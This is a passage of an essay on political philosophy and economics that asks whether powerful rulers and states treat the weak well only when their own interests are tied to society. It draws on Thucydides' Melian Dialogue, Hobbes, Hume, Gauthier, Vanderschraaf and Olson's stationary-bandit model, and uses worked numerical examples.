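# Whether the interests of those who control powerful technology are tied to the stability of society

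## The claim, and what would count for or against it

Rulers, leading states and the owners of decisive technologies can greatly help or harm other people without their consent. According to a common claim, such dominant actors treat others well only when they see their own long-term interests as tied to the whole, meaning the wider society, economy or international order in which they operate, including people with little power. Philosophers have argued about the claim since antiquity, and economists and political scientists have modelled parts of it. Politicians mostly use it to warn the strong. In *Davos 2026*, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), told the World Economic Forum that a hegemon cannot monetize its relationships indefinitely, because its allies will protect themselves by turning elsewhere. He was arguing against a line from the Greek historian Thucydides, that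 "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The line comes from the Melian Dialogue in Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. In that dialogue, the weaker side uses a version of the claim to ask for mercy.

### Melos and Athens

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that Spartans had colonised and that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The Athenian navy controlled the sea, which let Athens rule an empire of islands and coastal cities. The Athenian envoys demanded that Melos submit and pay tribute. Thucydides wrote up the negotiation as a dramatic dialogue, so his account is better evidence of how Greeks could argue about power than of what anyone on the island said.

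The Athenians refused to discuss justice, saying that questions of right arise only between equals in power. The Melians therefore argued from Athenian interest. They said that anyone who falls into danger benefits from a custom that lets people in danger appeal to what is fair. They called this a "common protection" and thought Athens needed it as much as anyone, because others would take the heaviest vengeance on Athens if it fell. They added that attacking a neutral would turn every other neutral into an enemy.

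The Athenian envoys answered both points. They said the end of their empire did not frighten them, because a rival power like Sparta is not so terrible to those it defeats. They had more to fear from an uprising by their own subjects, and they were content to run that risk. They worried little about the neutral states of the mainland, but they feared that islanders and restless subjects would see an independent Melos as proof of Athenian weakness. Both sides were therefore reasoning about the long-term interest of Athens, but they disagreed about what it was. Melos refused to submit, held out under siege into the winter and then surrendered. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and later sent 500 colonists of their own.

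Eleven years later Sparta captured or destroyed nearly the whole Athenian fleet. Xenophon describes the aftermath in *Xenophon in Seven Volumes*. Sparta's allies met to decide what to do with the prisoners, and heard that the Athenians had voted to cut off the right hand of every man they took alive. They put every Athenian prisoner to death except Adeimantus, who had opposed that vote in the Athenian assembly. When the news reached Athens nobody slept, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and several other peoples. Meanwhile the Spartan admiral Lysander gathered the surviving Melians and gave them back their island.

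In 404 BC Sparta called a congress of Greek cities, where Corinth and Thebes asked it to destroy Athens. The Spartans refused. According to *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*, a translated passage on the history website Livius, they said they would not enslave a city that had done such great things for Greece in its time of supreme danger. They meant the Persian invasions, some 75 years before. Athens instead had to pull down its walls, give up all but twelve ships, take back its exiles and follow Sparta in war.

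One can read this as a vindication of the Melians, since nearly the whole Greek world deserted Athens straight after the battle, the prisoners died partly for Athenian cruelty, and the one man with a record of restraint lived. But the Athenian envoys' forecast that Sparta would be a tolerable conqueror also came true, and Sparta's stated reason for sparing Athens had nothing to do with the custom the Melians had defended. Sparta probably had a strategic reason too, because it distrusted Thebes, which had already profited from Athenian losses and would have grown stronger still without Athens. There is also no sign that mercy at Melos would have changed a vote at the congress, since Thebes and Corinth had their own worry that a surviving Athens would become a Spartan satellite. Athens may have had a strong interest in fair treatment and endangered itself by ignoring it, or the interest may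 have been so weak that ignoring it did little harm.

### What exactly the claim asserts

The full claim has two parts, that a dominant actor treats others well when it sees its own long-term interests as tied to society as a whole, and that it does so only when it sees them that way.

"When" means that the tie is enough to produce good conduct. If so, anyone who wants the powerful to behave well need only create the tie, for instance by giving a ruler a share in what his subjects earn. "Only when" means that the tie is necessary, and that conscience, religion and habit never produce good conduct without it. Either half can be true without the other. The tie might reliably make rulers behave well even though some behave well without it, or it might be necessary and still fail whenever a ruler is rash or badly advised. The everyday version of the claim leaves out the "when" half, though people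 who repeat it tend to recommend ties as if they had shown that half too.

Whether the powerful behave "well" depends on what their conduct is compared with. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill every man in Mytilene, a rebellious ally, and to enslave the women and children. The next day the citizens repented of the cruelty and reversed the vote, but they still executed a little over a thousand Mytileneans without a proper trial. That was good conduct only in comparison with the first decree. The episode also complicates any simple account of Melos, because Athens was exposed to a future reversal of fortune both times but relented only at Mytilene.

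The word "sees" matters because an actor's choices depend on the tie he perceives, while what happens to him if he harms the whole depends on the tie that exists. The two differ whenever someone misjudges the situation, as the Melians said Athens was doing. Stating the claim in terms of perception makes it more plausible, but also much easier to protect from evidence, because any ruler who behaves badly can be said to have missed a tie that a well-behaved ruler saw.

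The historian and politician Macaulay criticized this move in 1829, in an essay included in *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*. He was responding to the philosopher James Mill, who had tried to deduce from human self-interest that every king and every aristocracy must plunder the people. Liberty Fund's *Mill-Macaulay Debate on Government* describes Mill's theory as a worst-case model in which government is something like a slave-driver. Macaulay replied that "men always act from self-interest" is either empty or false. It is empty if interest means whatever a man turns out to want, because then the rich man who skips dinner to save a shilling and the man who risks his life for an enemy both act from interest. Under any narrower meaning, there are exceptions everywhere. The claim about the powerful can avoid this problem if there is evidence of what an actor believed other than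 the conduct in dispute, such as private letters, the advice it received, or the precautions it paid for.

The same argument requires separating interests from values. Evidence can count for or against the claim only if "interests" means something limited, roughly wealth, safety and continued power. Values are then the things an actor cares about for their own sake, such as pity, faith, honour and loyalty. Concern for reputation can fall under either. A king who fears contempt because it leads to revolt is looking after his interests. But Macaulay observed that people also care intensely about the opinion of those who can never help or hurt them, even those who will live after them, and a king who wants posterity's praise is not acting from interest in this sense. That motive doesn't always improve his conduct, since Macaulay noted that the love of approval has led sovereigns into useless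 shows and wanton wars.

Finally, a dominant actor may have a strong interest in the stability of an order and none in the welfare of the people in it. Carney retold the Czech dissident Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer under communism who puts a party slogan in his window each morning. He doesn't believe it but wants to avoid trouble, and the system lasts because every other shopkeeper does the same. The party's leaders had tied their fortunes completely to that system, so they had a reason to keep the greengrocer obedient, but not to make him free or prosperous. In a harsher case, Sparta's citizens lived off the labour of the helots, a subject population of serfs, yet killed some 2,000 of them in about 425 BC. An interest in stability protects people when mistreating them would threaten the order and repression would not be an easier way to maintain it than treating them well.

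### Tocqueville's version

Serving others because it benefits oneself in the long run is usually called enlightened self-interest. The classic statement of the idea is the chapter on "interest rightly understood" in *Democracy in America*, by the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville. He reported that American moralists described sacrifice as being as necessary to the person who makes it as to the person who receives it, rather than as noble. By his account, Americans gave up part of their private interests to preserve the rest, while Europeans tried to keep everything and often lost it all.

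Tocqueville claimed only modest results for the principle. It produces small daily acts of self-denial but no great sacrifices, and it makes people orderly, moderate and far-sighted without making them virtuous. He still thought it the best available theory for his age, because it restrains the passions with the same motive that excites them. He also thought Americans sometimes acted on generous impulse and then explained it as calculation. The usual suspicion, which Sparta's speech about the Persian wars invites, is that actors present self-interest as generosity. Since the misdescription can run either way, an actor's own account of why it behaved well is weak evidence for either motive.

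He attached two conditions to the principle, and they matter more for rulers than for farmers. The first is that people understand their interest. He thought the principle's truths were plain to the educated, but he would not predict what the selfishness of the ignorant might lead to, and he wrote that "it remains to be seen how each man will understand his personal interest". The second is that people live long enough to be rewarded for their sacrifices. Many sacrifices find no reward in this life, so he thought the principle would be "very insufficient" without religious belief.

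Tocqueville also treats growing equality as a background condition for the doctrine of self-interest rightly understood. When a few rich and powerful men managed the world, he wrote, they liked to talk about the beauty of self-forgetfulness and studied its usefulness in secret. His Americans were citizens who constantly assisted one another and could expect assistance back. The claim about dominant actors applies the doctrine to people who need much less from their neighbours, and the Athenian envoys said that right stops counting between parties of unequal power. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the doctrine still holds for such people.

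### Stake, public goods, collective action and exit

Four terms describe what makes an actor's interests depend on the stability of society or frees them from it. Economists call something a *public good* if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the first property with a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting.

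Suppose that the light costs £1,000 and is worth £300 to each of ten households. Together they would gain £3,000 in benefits for £1,000, but no household will spend £1,000 alone to get £300. In a *collective action problem* like this one, all would gain if all contributed, but each does better by leaving it to the others. EBSCO's *Public good (economics)* identifies free riding as the cause and government provision, paid for by taxes, as the usual remedy. The Melians' "common protection" has the same structure. Every Greek city gained from a custom of mercy, but each could hope that the others would keep it while it made an exception for itself.

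If one landlady owns six of the ten houses and collects the benefit in rent, her *stake*, the share of a gain or loss to the whole that falls on her, is 60 per cent. The light is worth £1,800 to her, so she will pay for it alone. A stake also discourages harm. If dumping rubbish in the street saves her £500 and costs the street £1,000, she bears £600 of the damage and has reason not to do it. If she owned only one house, she would bear £100 and still profit. In general, an act that brings an actor a private gain *G* and causes the whole a loss *L* is against the actor's interest only if *sL > G*, where *s* is the actor's stake. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of rulers on this kind of reasoning.

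*Exit* is the ability to escape the consequences of damage to society. A landlady who can sell all her houses at full price before any buyer notices the rubbish loses very little from it, however many houses she owns.

### What would refute it

The "when" half fails if an actor has a strong tie, knows it, and behaves badly anyway. Macaulay believed that history was full of such cases. Despots plunder their subjects, he wrote, though experience has shown them that they are eating the seed-corn of their future revenue. His example was Louis XIV of France, who spent millions on palaces and tens of millions on advancing his grandson, ended up courting money-lenders to support his own household, and bitterly regretted it. His regret is good evidence that the tie was real, but not that he saw it while he was building Versailles. The example therefore counts against a claim about real ties but not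 against one about perceived ties. The envoys at Melos are closer to a true test, since they had just heard the argument and said they accepted the risk, though they also denied that the risk was large.

An actor with no tie who behaves well at a sacrifice to itself would count against "only when". The sacrifice is essential, because kindness that requires none may reflect only indifference. Sparta's decision to spare Athens in 404 BC is a doubtful example, since it may have served Sparta's interests against Thebes. By 395 BC Athens was at war with Sparta again, alongside Thebes and Corinth, but nobody had foreseen that harm to Sparta, so it is little evidence of Sparta's motive.

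Denmark shows how hard such cases can be to judge. Mill conceded that the Danes, under an absolute king, were as well governed as any people in Europe. That looks like good conduct by a ruler with nothing to fear. A reply to Macaulay in the *Westminster Review*, which Macaulay took to be the work of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, argued that the people would remove the king the moment he started to behave like Caligula. This may well be right about Denmark. However, anyone who looks for a tie after seeing the conduct will generally find one, and the "only when" half of the claim then becomes as empty as the maxim that Macaulay mocked. A fair test needs ties that can be established before the conduct is known, such as the share of output that a ruler takes in tax, or the number of years he can expect to stay in power.

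Macaulay also objected that the question is one of degree. Everyone has some desires that push them to injure their neighbours and some that push them to help. Several hundred absolute princes had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries, and he doubted that even one had reduced his people to bare subsistence, as Mill's theory required. If he is right, a single well-chosen example of a ruler can refute only the universal form of the claim, which few people need to defend. A more careful version says that stronger ties make good conduct more common, and that good conduct without them is rare. Refuting the first part would require comparing many rulers in otherwise similar circumstances and finding that those with strong ties behaved no better than the rest. The second part would fail if actors who had nothing to lose by behaving badly fairly often made real sacrifices to behave well.

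## Whether self-interest gives the strong a reason to treat the weak well

In Plato's *The Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Glaucon presents a theory of justice as a compromise. According to this theory, people gain by wronging others but lose more when others wrong them. After experiencing both, and finding that they cannot get the gain without the loss, they agree to give up both. They make laws and call obedience to them justice. This is worse for a person than wronging others with impunity, but better than suffering wrong with no means of retaliation. Glaucon adds that a man strong enough to resist such an agreement would be mad to accept it.

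Glaucon doesn't believe the theory himself, but he cannot find the mistake in it and wants Socrates to find it for him. Philosophers have since tried to show that self-interest gives even the strong a reason to be just. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Other people can seriously harm anyone, however strong.
2. Nobody can protect himself without help.
3. People refuse to help anyone they expect to betray them.
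4. They can usually tell who will betray them.
5. The people whose help the strong need are the same people the strong might want to mistreat, or will at least take their side.

If all five hold, a strong actor does best by dealing fairly with the weak. Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who gave the argument its best-known form, defended versions of the first four but left out the fifth.

### The ring of Gyges

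Glaucon attacks the idea that others can tell who is unjust. He tells of Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, who finds a ring that lets him become invisible at will. Gyges gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would end up behaving like Gyges, because people are just only when they cannot safely be unjust.

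Glaucon's story is weak evidence about human behaviour, because he only asserts what the just man would do. It is more useful for separating motives. Glaucon goes on to ask for a cleaner comparison, between an unjust man with a perfect reputation for justice and a just man whom everyone believes to be a villain until he dies. If the just man also had a good reputation, nobody could tell whether he cared about justice or about the honours and rewards that a good reputation brings.

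Socrates spends much of the remaining dialogue arguing that the just man is happier even so, because injustice disorders the soul of the person who commits it. If that is right, the ring gives nobody a good reason to do wrong. But the answer counts the condition of a man's soul among his interests. If interests include only wealth, safety and continued power, Socrates leaves Glaucon's case standing, and a ruler who cares for nothing else will not find the reply persuasive. (Immanuel Kant later denied that conduct from self-interest has moral worth at all, but that is a question about how to judge the ruler, and not about what he will do.)

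The ring makes Gyges invisible, but he still needs the queen's help to kill the king. Hobbes based his argument on this kind of dependence on others.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the premise that people are roughly equal in strength. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to fear the other and strike first. Where no common power keeps order, this leads to a war of everyone against everyone, with no farming, trade or building, because nobody can count on keeping what he produces. Fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life then give everyone a reason to make peace, in which each person gives up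 as much liberty against others as they give up against him.

In the same chapter, however, Hobbes says that the most reasonable way for a frightened man to secure himself is to master as many people as he can, until he sees no other power great enough to endanger him. Among equals this leads to a war that nobody can win, but someone with a real chance of mastering everyone else has a reason to take it.

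In a later chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes considers the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The line paraphrases a psalm in which the fool denies God, and Springborg (2010) points out in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that people could bring that charge against Hobbes himself. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call breaking them unjust, but he asks whether breaking one might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when the gain would let a man disregard "the power of other men". His main example is seizing a kingdom.

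Hobbes replies that an act is reasonable or unreasonable according to what the person could foresee, so a reckless breach of covenant that happens to succeed was still reckless. In a state of war, nobody can hope to survive on his own strength or wit, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, and no group that unites for defence will take in or keep such a man unless it makes a mistake about him. Nobody can reasonably stake his life on other people's mistakes. By the same reasoning, Hobbes argues that seizing a throne is unreasonable, because the attempt will probably fail and a usurper who succeeds teaches others to do the same to him.

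A man who breaks his word in secret does not declare that he is willing to break it, which weakens Hobbes's argument. Hobbes can still reply that the man is gambling on the errors of others, but this reply is much weaker when the breach is small and well hidden than when discovery means death. The argument has a more serious problem with dominant actors. Hobbes says that a man whom society casts out will perish, but this is true only of someone who cannot defend himself alone. The Foole had asked about a gain that would free a man from needing others, and Hobbes's answer assumes that the man still needs them.

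*Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a chapter near the middle of *Leviathan*, shows that Hobbes knew where the argument stops applying. He writes that people set up a government by consent because none of them could rule the rest by force. If one man had had irresistible power, there would have been "no reason why he should not by that power have ruled" at his own discretion. Hobbes attributes such power only to God, and says it gives God the right to afflict people whether or not they have sinned.

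Every human ruler depends on other people, since even a tyrant has to sleep and needs someone to guard the door. Hobbes's reply to the Foole therefore gives a tyrant a reason to keep faith with his guards, but it does not follow that he has a reason to keep faith with the peasants they keep down. The citizens of Sparta, for example, relied on one another in battle and killed thousands of helots. Hobbes's argument would have given a Spartan a reason to spare the helots only if some of the men he relied on had objected to the killing.

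Hobbes had a separate argument for rulers who already hold power. In his theory, subjects cannot accuse the sovereign of doing them an injury, so the duty to keep covenants gives them little protection and they have to rely on an interest they share with him. *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution* says that a monarch's riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength, and reputation of his subjects", so a king whose subjects are poor, weak or quarrelling is himself poor and insecure. Hobbes admits that a ruler will mostly choose his private interest when it clashes with the public one, and that a king can take everything a subject owns to enrich a favourite. The shared interest therefore protects subjects as a group but not each individual. It also depends on the king having no other source of riches, since otherwise he would have less reason to care whether his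 subjects had any.

### Hume's two problems

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that rules of justice exist because they are useful and lapse when they are not. If nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone loved his neighbour as himself, nobody would have thought of property. The rules also lapse under extreme scarcity or among violent people, as when shipwreck survivors seize whatever will keep them afloat, or when a decent man falls among ruffians and has to defend himself.

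Hume then imagines creatures who live among human beings and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concludes that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, because society, in his view, "supposes a degree of equality". They could own nothing against our will and would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Only our compassion would restrain us. The Athenian envoys had argued much the same about Melos, but they did not appeal to compassion.

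Hume compared three real cases. He thought that animals are plainly too weak to make people feel their resentment. The case of Europeans in the Americas was more complicated. He took European superiority for granted, but wrote that it "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward the native population as toward animals, which suggests that the settlers exaggerated their own invulnerability. They threw off all restraints of justice, he wrote, "and even of humanity". This is awkward for his theory, because humanity was supposed to protect the creatures whom justice did not, yet both failed in his one historical example of people who thought themselves beyond resentment.

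Hume's third case is women. He says that men acting together have the bodily strength to keep women in slavery everywhere, and that in many nations they deny women any property. Yet he argues that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" of men by charm and persuasion, and to share the rights of society with them. This explanation is patronising, and it overstates how far women shared those rights, since the law of his own day gave a married woman's property largely to her husband. His reasoning is still useful because it shows how people who could not win a fight might gain protection. They need enough of the strong to have a personal reason to side with them that the strong no longer act together.

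The other problem is in the last section of the same book, *Conclusion*, where Hume describes a "sensible knave". The knave knows that society could not survive without respect for property, but he also sees that one theft or broken promise may add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably damaging society. So he generally keeps the rules but breaks them whenever he would gain by it. In the terms used for the landlady and her rubbish, his private gain *G* exceeds *sL*, his share of the loss, so he free-rides on other people's honesty even though he has a stake in a stable order.

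Hume admits that he will struggle to satisfy anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer, but he offers three considerations. Decent people are too repelled by treachery for profit to tempt them into it. Knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often meet a temptation too large to resist, get caught and lose everyone's trust for good. Even a knave who is never caught has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

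Only the danger of getting caught appeals to self-interest in the narrow sense, and it weakens as a person grows more powerful. Loss of trust ruins a merchant, because he needs people to deal with him voluntarily. A ruler who can compel people to deal with him loses less, and may be able to punish those who talk about what he did. Revulsion and self-respect don't depend on power, so they might restrain a dominant actor as well as anyone else, but only if he feels them. Hume thought that men who fail in their duty to society would mostly like to be generous and humane, but do not feel that they are. That is a claim about values, so it doesn't help show that interest alone gives the strong a reason to treat the weak well.

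### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tried to answer the knave without appealing to the knave's feelings. The philosopher starts with situations in which, if each person pursues his own interest directly, the result is worse for everyone than another possible outcome. He compares two dispositions a person might have in such situations. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever benefits him most each time, so he cheats whenever he can. A *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements with people he expects to keep theirs, as long as he does better with an agreement than without one, and refuses to cooperate with people he expects to cheat.

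The constrained maximiser passes up some profitable betrayals. In return he gets opportunities that others withhold from known cheats. Everything depends on how well people can read one another. If everyone's disposition were plain to see, the constrained maximiser would cooperate with his own kind and never lose to a cheat. If dispositions were completely hidden, as with the ring of Gyges, cheats would do better. Gauthier assumed that people are in between, or "translucent", and worked out how translucent they have to be. His condition uses five quantities:

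- *u″* is what an actor gets when both sides cooperate.
- *u′* is what it gets when there is no cooperation. Both are on a scale where cheating a trusting partner is worth 1 and trusting a partner who cheats is worth 0, with *u″* greater than *u′*.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
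- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will mistake him for an honest partner, and lose by it.

Both kinds of actor start from *u′*, the payoff without cooperation. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*, and when they recognise each other he gains *u″ − u′*. He meets a cheat with probability *1 − r*, and when he is fooled he loses *u′*. His expected payoff is therefore *u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′*. A straightforward maximiser gains only by fooling a constrained one, which gives him *u′ + rq(1 − u′)*. Constraint pays better when

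*p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))*

This means successful recognition must be sufficiently more common than costly mistakes. If *u″* = 2/3, *u′* = 1/3, and half the population is constrained (*r* = 1/2), the first fraction is 2 and the second is 1, so recognition must be more than three times as likely as a mistake.

The threshold is higher for a more self-sufficient actor. In an illustration that is not Gauthier's, only one number changes: the actor gets 0.6 without any agreement, perhaps because it can already take most of what it wants. It still gains from cooperation, but only 1/15 of the scale instead of 1/3. The first fraction is now 6 and the second is 9, so the threshold rises to 15. The table compares the two actors when *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, a ratio of 6.

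| | Actor that needs agreement | Actor that does well without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff without agreement, *u′* | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Gain from agreement, *u″ − u′* | 1/3 | 1/15 |
| Value that *p/q* must exceed | 3 | 15 |
| Expected payoff from constraint | 0.417 | 0.590 |
| Expected payoff from cheating when possible | 0.367 | 0.620 |

Even among the same people, who are equally able to detect cheats, the first actor should keep its agreements and the second should not. Constraint leaves the second actor slightly worse off than having no dealings with anyone. An actor that does better without agreement has a weaker reason to keep its word, but only because it gains less from agreement. When *r* is 1/2, the threshold is exactly 1 divided by that gain. A very strong actor that still had a great deal to gain by cooperating would therefore have a good reason to be trustworthy.

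Two further differences make matters worse for those who deal with a dominant actor. Gauthier's condition uses a single *q* for everyone, but a government with spies and censors can learn a lot about other people while hiding its own intentions, so it will succeed more often when it cheats. Its position may also change. An actor that sincerely became a constrained maximiser when it needed others has a reason to stop if a new weapon or source of income raises its *u′* from 1/3 to 0.6. Gauthier can reply that anyone ready to reconsider in this way was never truly constrained, and that careful partners would have noticed, but this only helps partners who find out while they can still refuse to deal.

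Gauthier also wanted a rule against using force to improve one's position before bargaining starts. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning 1990) quotes it as a ban on "worsening the situation of others", except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. Worsening someone's situation means leaving them worse off than they would have been in one's absence. A lord therefore breaks the rule if he burns a village, but not if he watches the villagers starve when they would have starved without him.

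The strong need a reason to follow even this limited rule. Gauthier tells a story about masters who tire of paying for whips and overseers and offer to free their slaves if the slaves keep serving them voluntarily. Everyone seems to gain, but once the coercion is gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep a bargain that only made sense under threat. Gauthier concludes that lasting voluntary cooperation needs a fair starting point. The masters could instead decide to keep using coercion. They have a reason to accept Gauthier's rule only if coercion is expensive or willing workers produce much more than slaves do.

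### People with nothing to bargain with

In these theories, which philosophers call *justice as mutual advantage*, justice is a set of rules that people follow because everyone who follows them benefits. The British political philosopher Brian Barry contrasted this view with justice as impartiality. He objected that mutual advantage makes people's claims depend on their bargaining power, so that those with no power have no claims. Gauthier accepted much of this objection, writing that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

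Barry's objection is moral. It gives good reason to think that a theory of mutual advantage is not the whole truth about justice, but the theory could still be right about what the strong have reason to do. If so, the objection adds to the worry about dominant actors, because the powerless would have claims of justice that self-interest gives nobody a reason to honour.

In a passage that Schmidtz (2012) quotes in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a society's basic framework for cooperation determines who belongs to "the class of contributors". He objects that a theory based on reciprocity cannot judge whether that framework is just. An economy that depends on literacy, for example, turns some people who could have contributed on a farm into non-contributors. The powerful often have a large say in which framework a society adopts. A landowner who replaces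 tenants with sheep breaks no agreement with contributors, but he changes who the contributors are. Schmidtz keeps reciprocity at the centre of a just society but treats every principle as only one element of justice, so other principles could protect the displaced tenants.

The best-developed defence of mutual advantage comes from Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who uses game theory. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he uses the name "Vulnerability Objection" for the complaint that such theories deny vulnerable people the benefits of justice. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (Sugden, 2021) reports that he counts people as vulnerable if they cannot contribute to the cooperative surplus by their own efforts. He takes the objection seriously enough to say that theories that exclude these people, like Hume's, are not proper accounts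 of justice at all.

Vanderschraaf replies that a society of self-interested people can include the vulnerable if its members deal with one another repeatedly. In each round of his model, some people have something to give and others need it, and the vulnerable are always in need. People who can give may withhold help from anyone who wrongly refused to help someone else, whether or not that person was vulnerable. A selfish person will then help a neighbour who can never repay him, because otherwise third parties will not help him when he needs it.

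Suppose each farmer in a village has a bad harvest one year in five. In good years every farmer gives one bushel of grain to those with bad harvests. Each of them receives four bushels, which are worth as much to a hungry farmer as ten in an ordinary year. On average a farmer gives 0.8 bushels a year and gets the equivalent of 2. Now suppose farmers must also give half a bushel, in good years, to villagers with disabilities who never have a harvest. Each farmer then gives an average of 1.2 bushels a year, which is still less than 2. If the village cuts off anyone who refuses to give the extra half bushel, a farmer who refuses keeps half a bushel once but loses an average net gain of 0.8 bushels every year afterward, so he will give it as long as he cares enough about the years to come.

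The village also shows the limits of the reply. If the farmers helped only each other, their net gain would be 1.2 bushels a year instead of 0.8, and that custom would be just as stable. Repeated dealings make it possible for selfish people to protect the vulnerable without making it likely. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (2022) makes the same distinction. A proof that protection is possible answers critics who call it impossible, but defenders of mutual advantage cannot guarantee protection. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes Vanderschraaf's principles of justice as those that rational, self-interested agents would choose when their interests partly conflict. The farmers could choose either custom, and selfish ones would prefer to help only each other because they would gain more.

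The debate about the vulnerable also concerns only some of the people whom dominant actors mistreat. Vanderschraaf's definition covers those who cannot contribute, but the helots produced most of Sparta's food, and slaves everywhere have produced a great deal for their masters. Contributing did not protect them, because it protects people only if they are able to withhold their work.

### When power is lasting

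The village custom works because each year's givers expect to need help in some later year. A landlord who owned the only irrigated land would rarely have a bad harvest. If he lost as much by giving help and gained as much by receiving it as the other farmers do, he would benefit from joining the full custom only if he expected more than 13 bad years in a hundred. If he expected only five, he would give up about 1.4 bushels a year for help worth 0.5, so the threat of losing that help would not persuade him to join. The villagers would have to threaten to withhold something else he values, such as their labour.

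The Melians' appeal to a common protection also depended on the prospect that the strong might one day be weak. A ruler who sees a one in ten chance of ever falling should count only a tenth of the value of the mercy he would then need, and weigh that against all of what he would give up by showing restraint today. He must also believe that his restraint would affect how others treated him, and it is doubtful that it would have done so for Athens.

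Defenders of the argument can answer that nobody knows his power will last. Even Athens fell. Hobbes was right that people should judge an act by what they could foresee, and a ruler can nearly always foresee some chance of ruin, so even very strong actors have some reason for restraint. But the same uncertainty gives them a reason to remove every rival who might endanger them, as Hobbes recommended to frightened men. Guards, walls and informers also protect against a fall, and a ruler who can buy them cheaply will have less need of the goodwill of the weak.

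Vanderschraaf's reply works for actors who expect to change places with others, and through them it can extend to people who have nothing to offer. It gives an actor with secure power who needs nobody no reason to treat the weak well. Most rulers are in between, since they need a limited number of soldiers, officials and suppliers. Self-interest protects the weak if those people stay loyal only to a ruler who treats the weak decently. A king who orders his soldiers to burn a village has more to fear if they are the sons of his peasants than if they are foreign mercenaries, whose loyalty depends mainly on pay.

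## How large a share of the gains a ruler must have

Hobbes thought that a king has a reason to look after his subjects because his riches come from theirs, but he did not say how strong that reason is. The American economist Mancur Olson worked out an answer by first considering thieves. In his theory, what a selfish ruler will do for his subjects depends on the share of their income he receives.

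### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. Each led an armed band, conquered some territory, taxed the people in it heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, was puzzled that most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the roving bandits soon moved on.

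Olson argues that a *roving bandit* has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. People who expect this produce very little, so there is little to steal. A *stationary bandit* keeps other thieves out and takes part of what people earn every year. He collects more in the long run if he leaves them enough to make work and saving worthwhile. He has a reason to forbid murder and maiming, because the victims pay him taxes. He also has a reason to pay for anything that raises his tax revenue by more than it costs. This reasoning assumes that he expects to stay in power, and many rulers cannot count on that.

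Olson believed that governments of large populations normally began in this way rather than by agreement. He thought that a band of 50 or 100 hunter-gatherers could agree to keep the peace, but that the collective action problem was too severe in a society of a million, where each person gets about a millionth of the benefit. He wrote that nobody had ever found a large society that obtained order through an agreement among its members.

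Mancur Olson rejected the common description of autocracies as predatory. He said a settled ruler is less like a wolf among elk than like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because ranchers raise cattle to sell for meat.

### What a ruler spends on his subjects

A ruler who collects a third of any increase in his country's income has what Olson called an *encompassing interest* in the country, a stake large enough that he cares how productive it is. He pays the whole cost of a road or a court and gets back a third of the income it creates, so he keeps spending until the last coin raises national income by three coins, of which he receives one. In general, he stops when the last coin raises national income by the reciprocal of his share.

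If *S* is the ruler's share, *G* is what he spends on public goods, and *Y(G)* is the output that results, he stops where

*S × Y′(G) = 1*

Here *Y′(G)* is the extra output from one more unit of spending. Spending is best for society as a whole when *Y′(G)* = 1, so any ruler with a share below 1 stops spending too early.

Suppose that output is *Y* = 100 + 20√*G*, where *G* is spending on public goods, and ignore for the moment that taxes discourage work. The country produces 100 with no public goods. One more unit of spending adds 10/√*G* to output, and a ruler who receives a share *S* of output spends until his share of that addition equals the unit spent, so *G* = 100*S*². The best level of spending for society is 100, which raises output to 300 and leaves a net gain of 100 after the cost of the public goods. A ruler with a third of the output spends only 11.1 but achieves 56 per cent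 of that gain, because he funds the most useful projects first. A ruler with a twentieth spends 0.25 and achieves about 10 per cent.

| Ruler's share, *S* | Spending on public goods, *G* | Output, *Y* | Part of the possible net gain | Output left to the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 110 | 10% | 104.5 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 150 | 44% | 112.5 |
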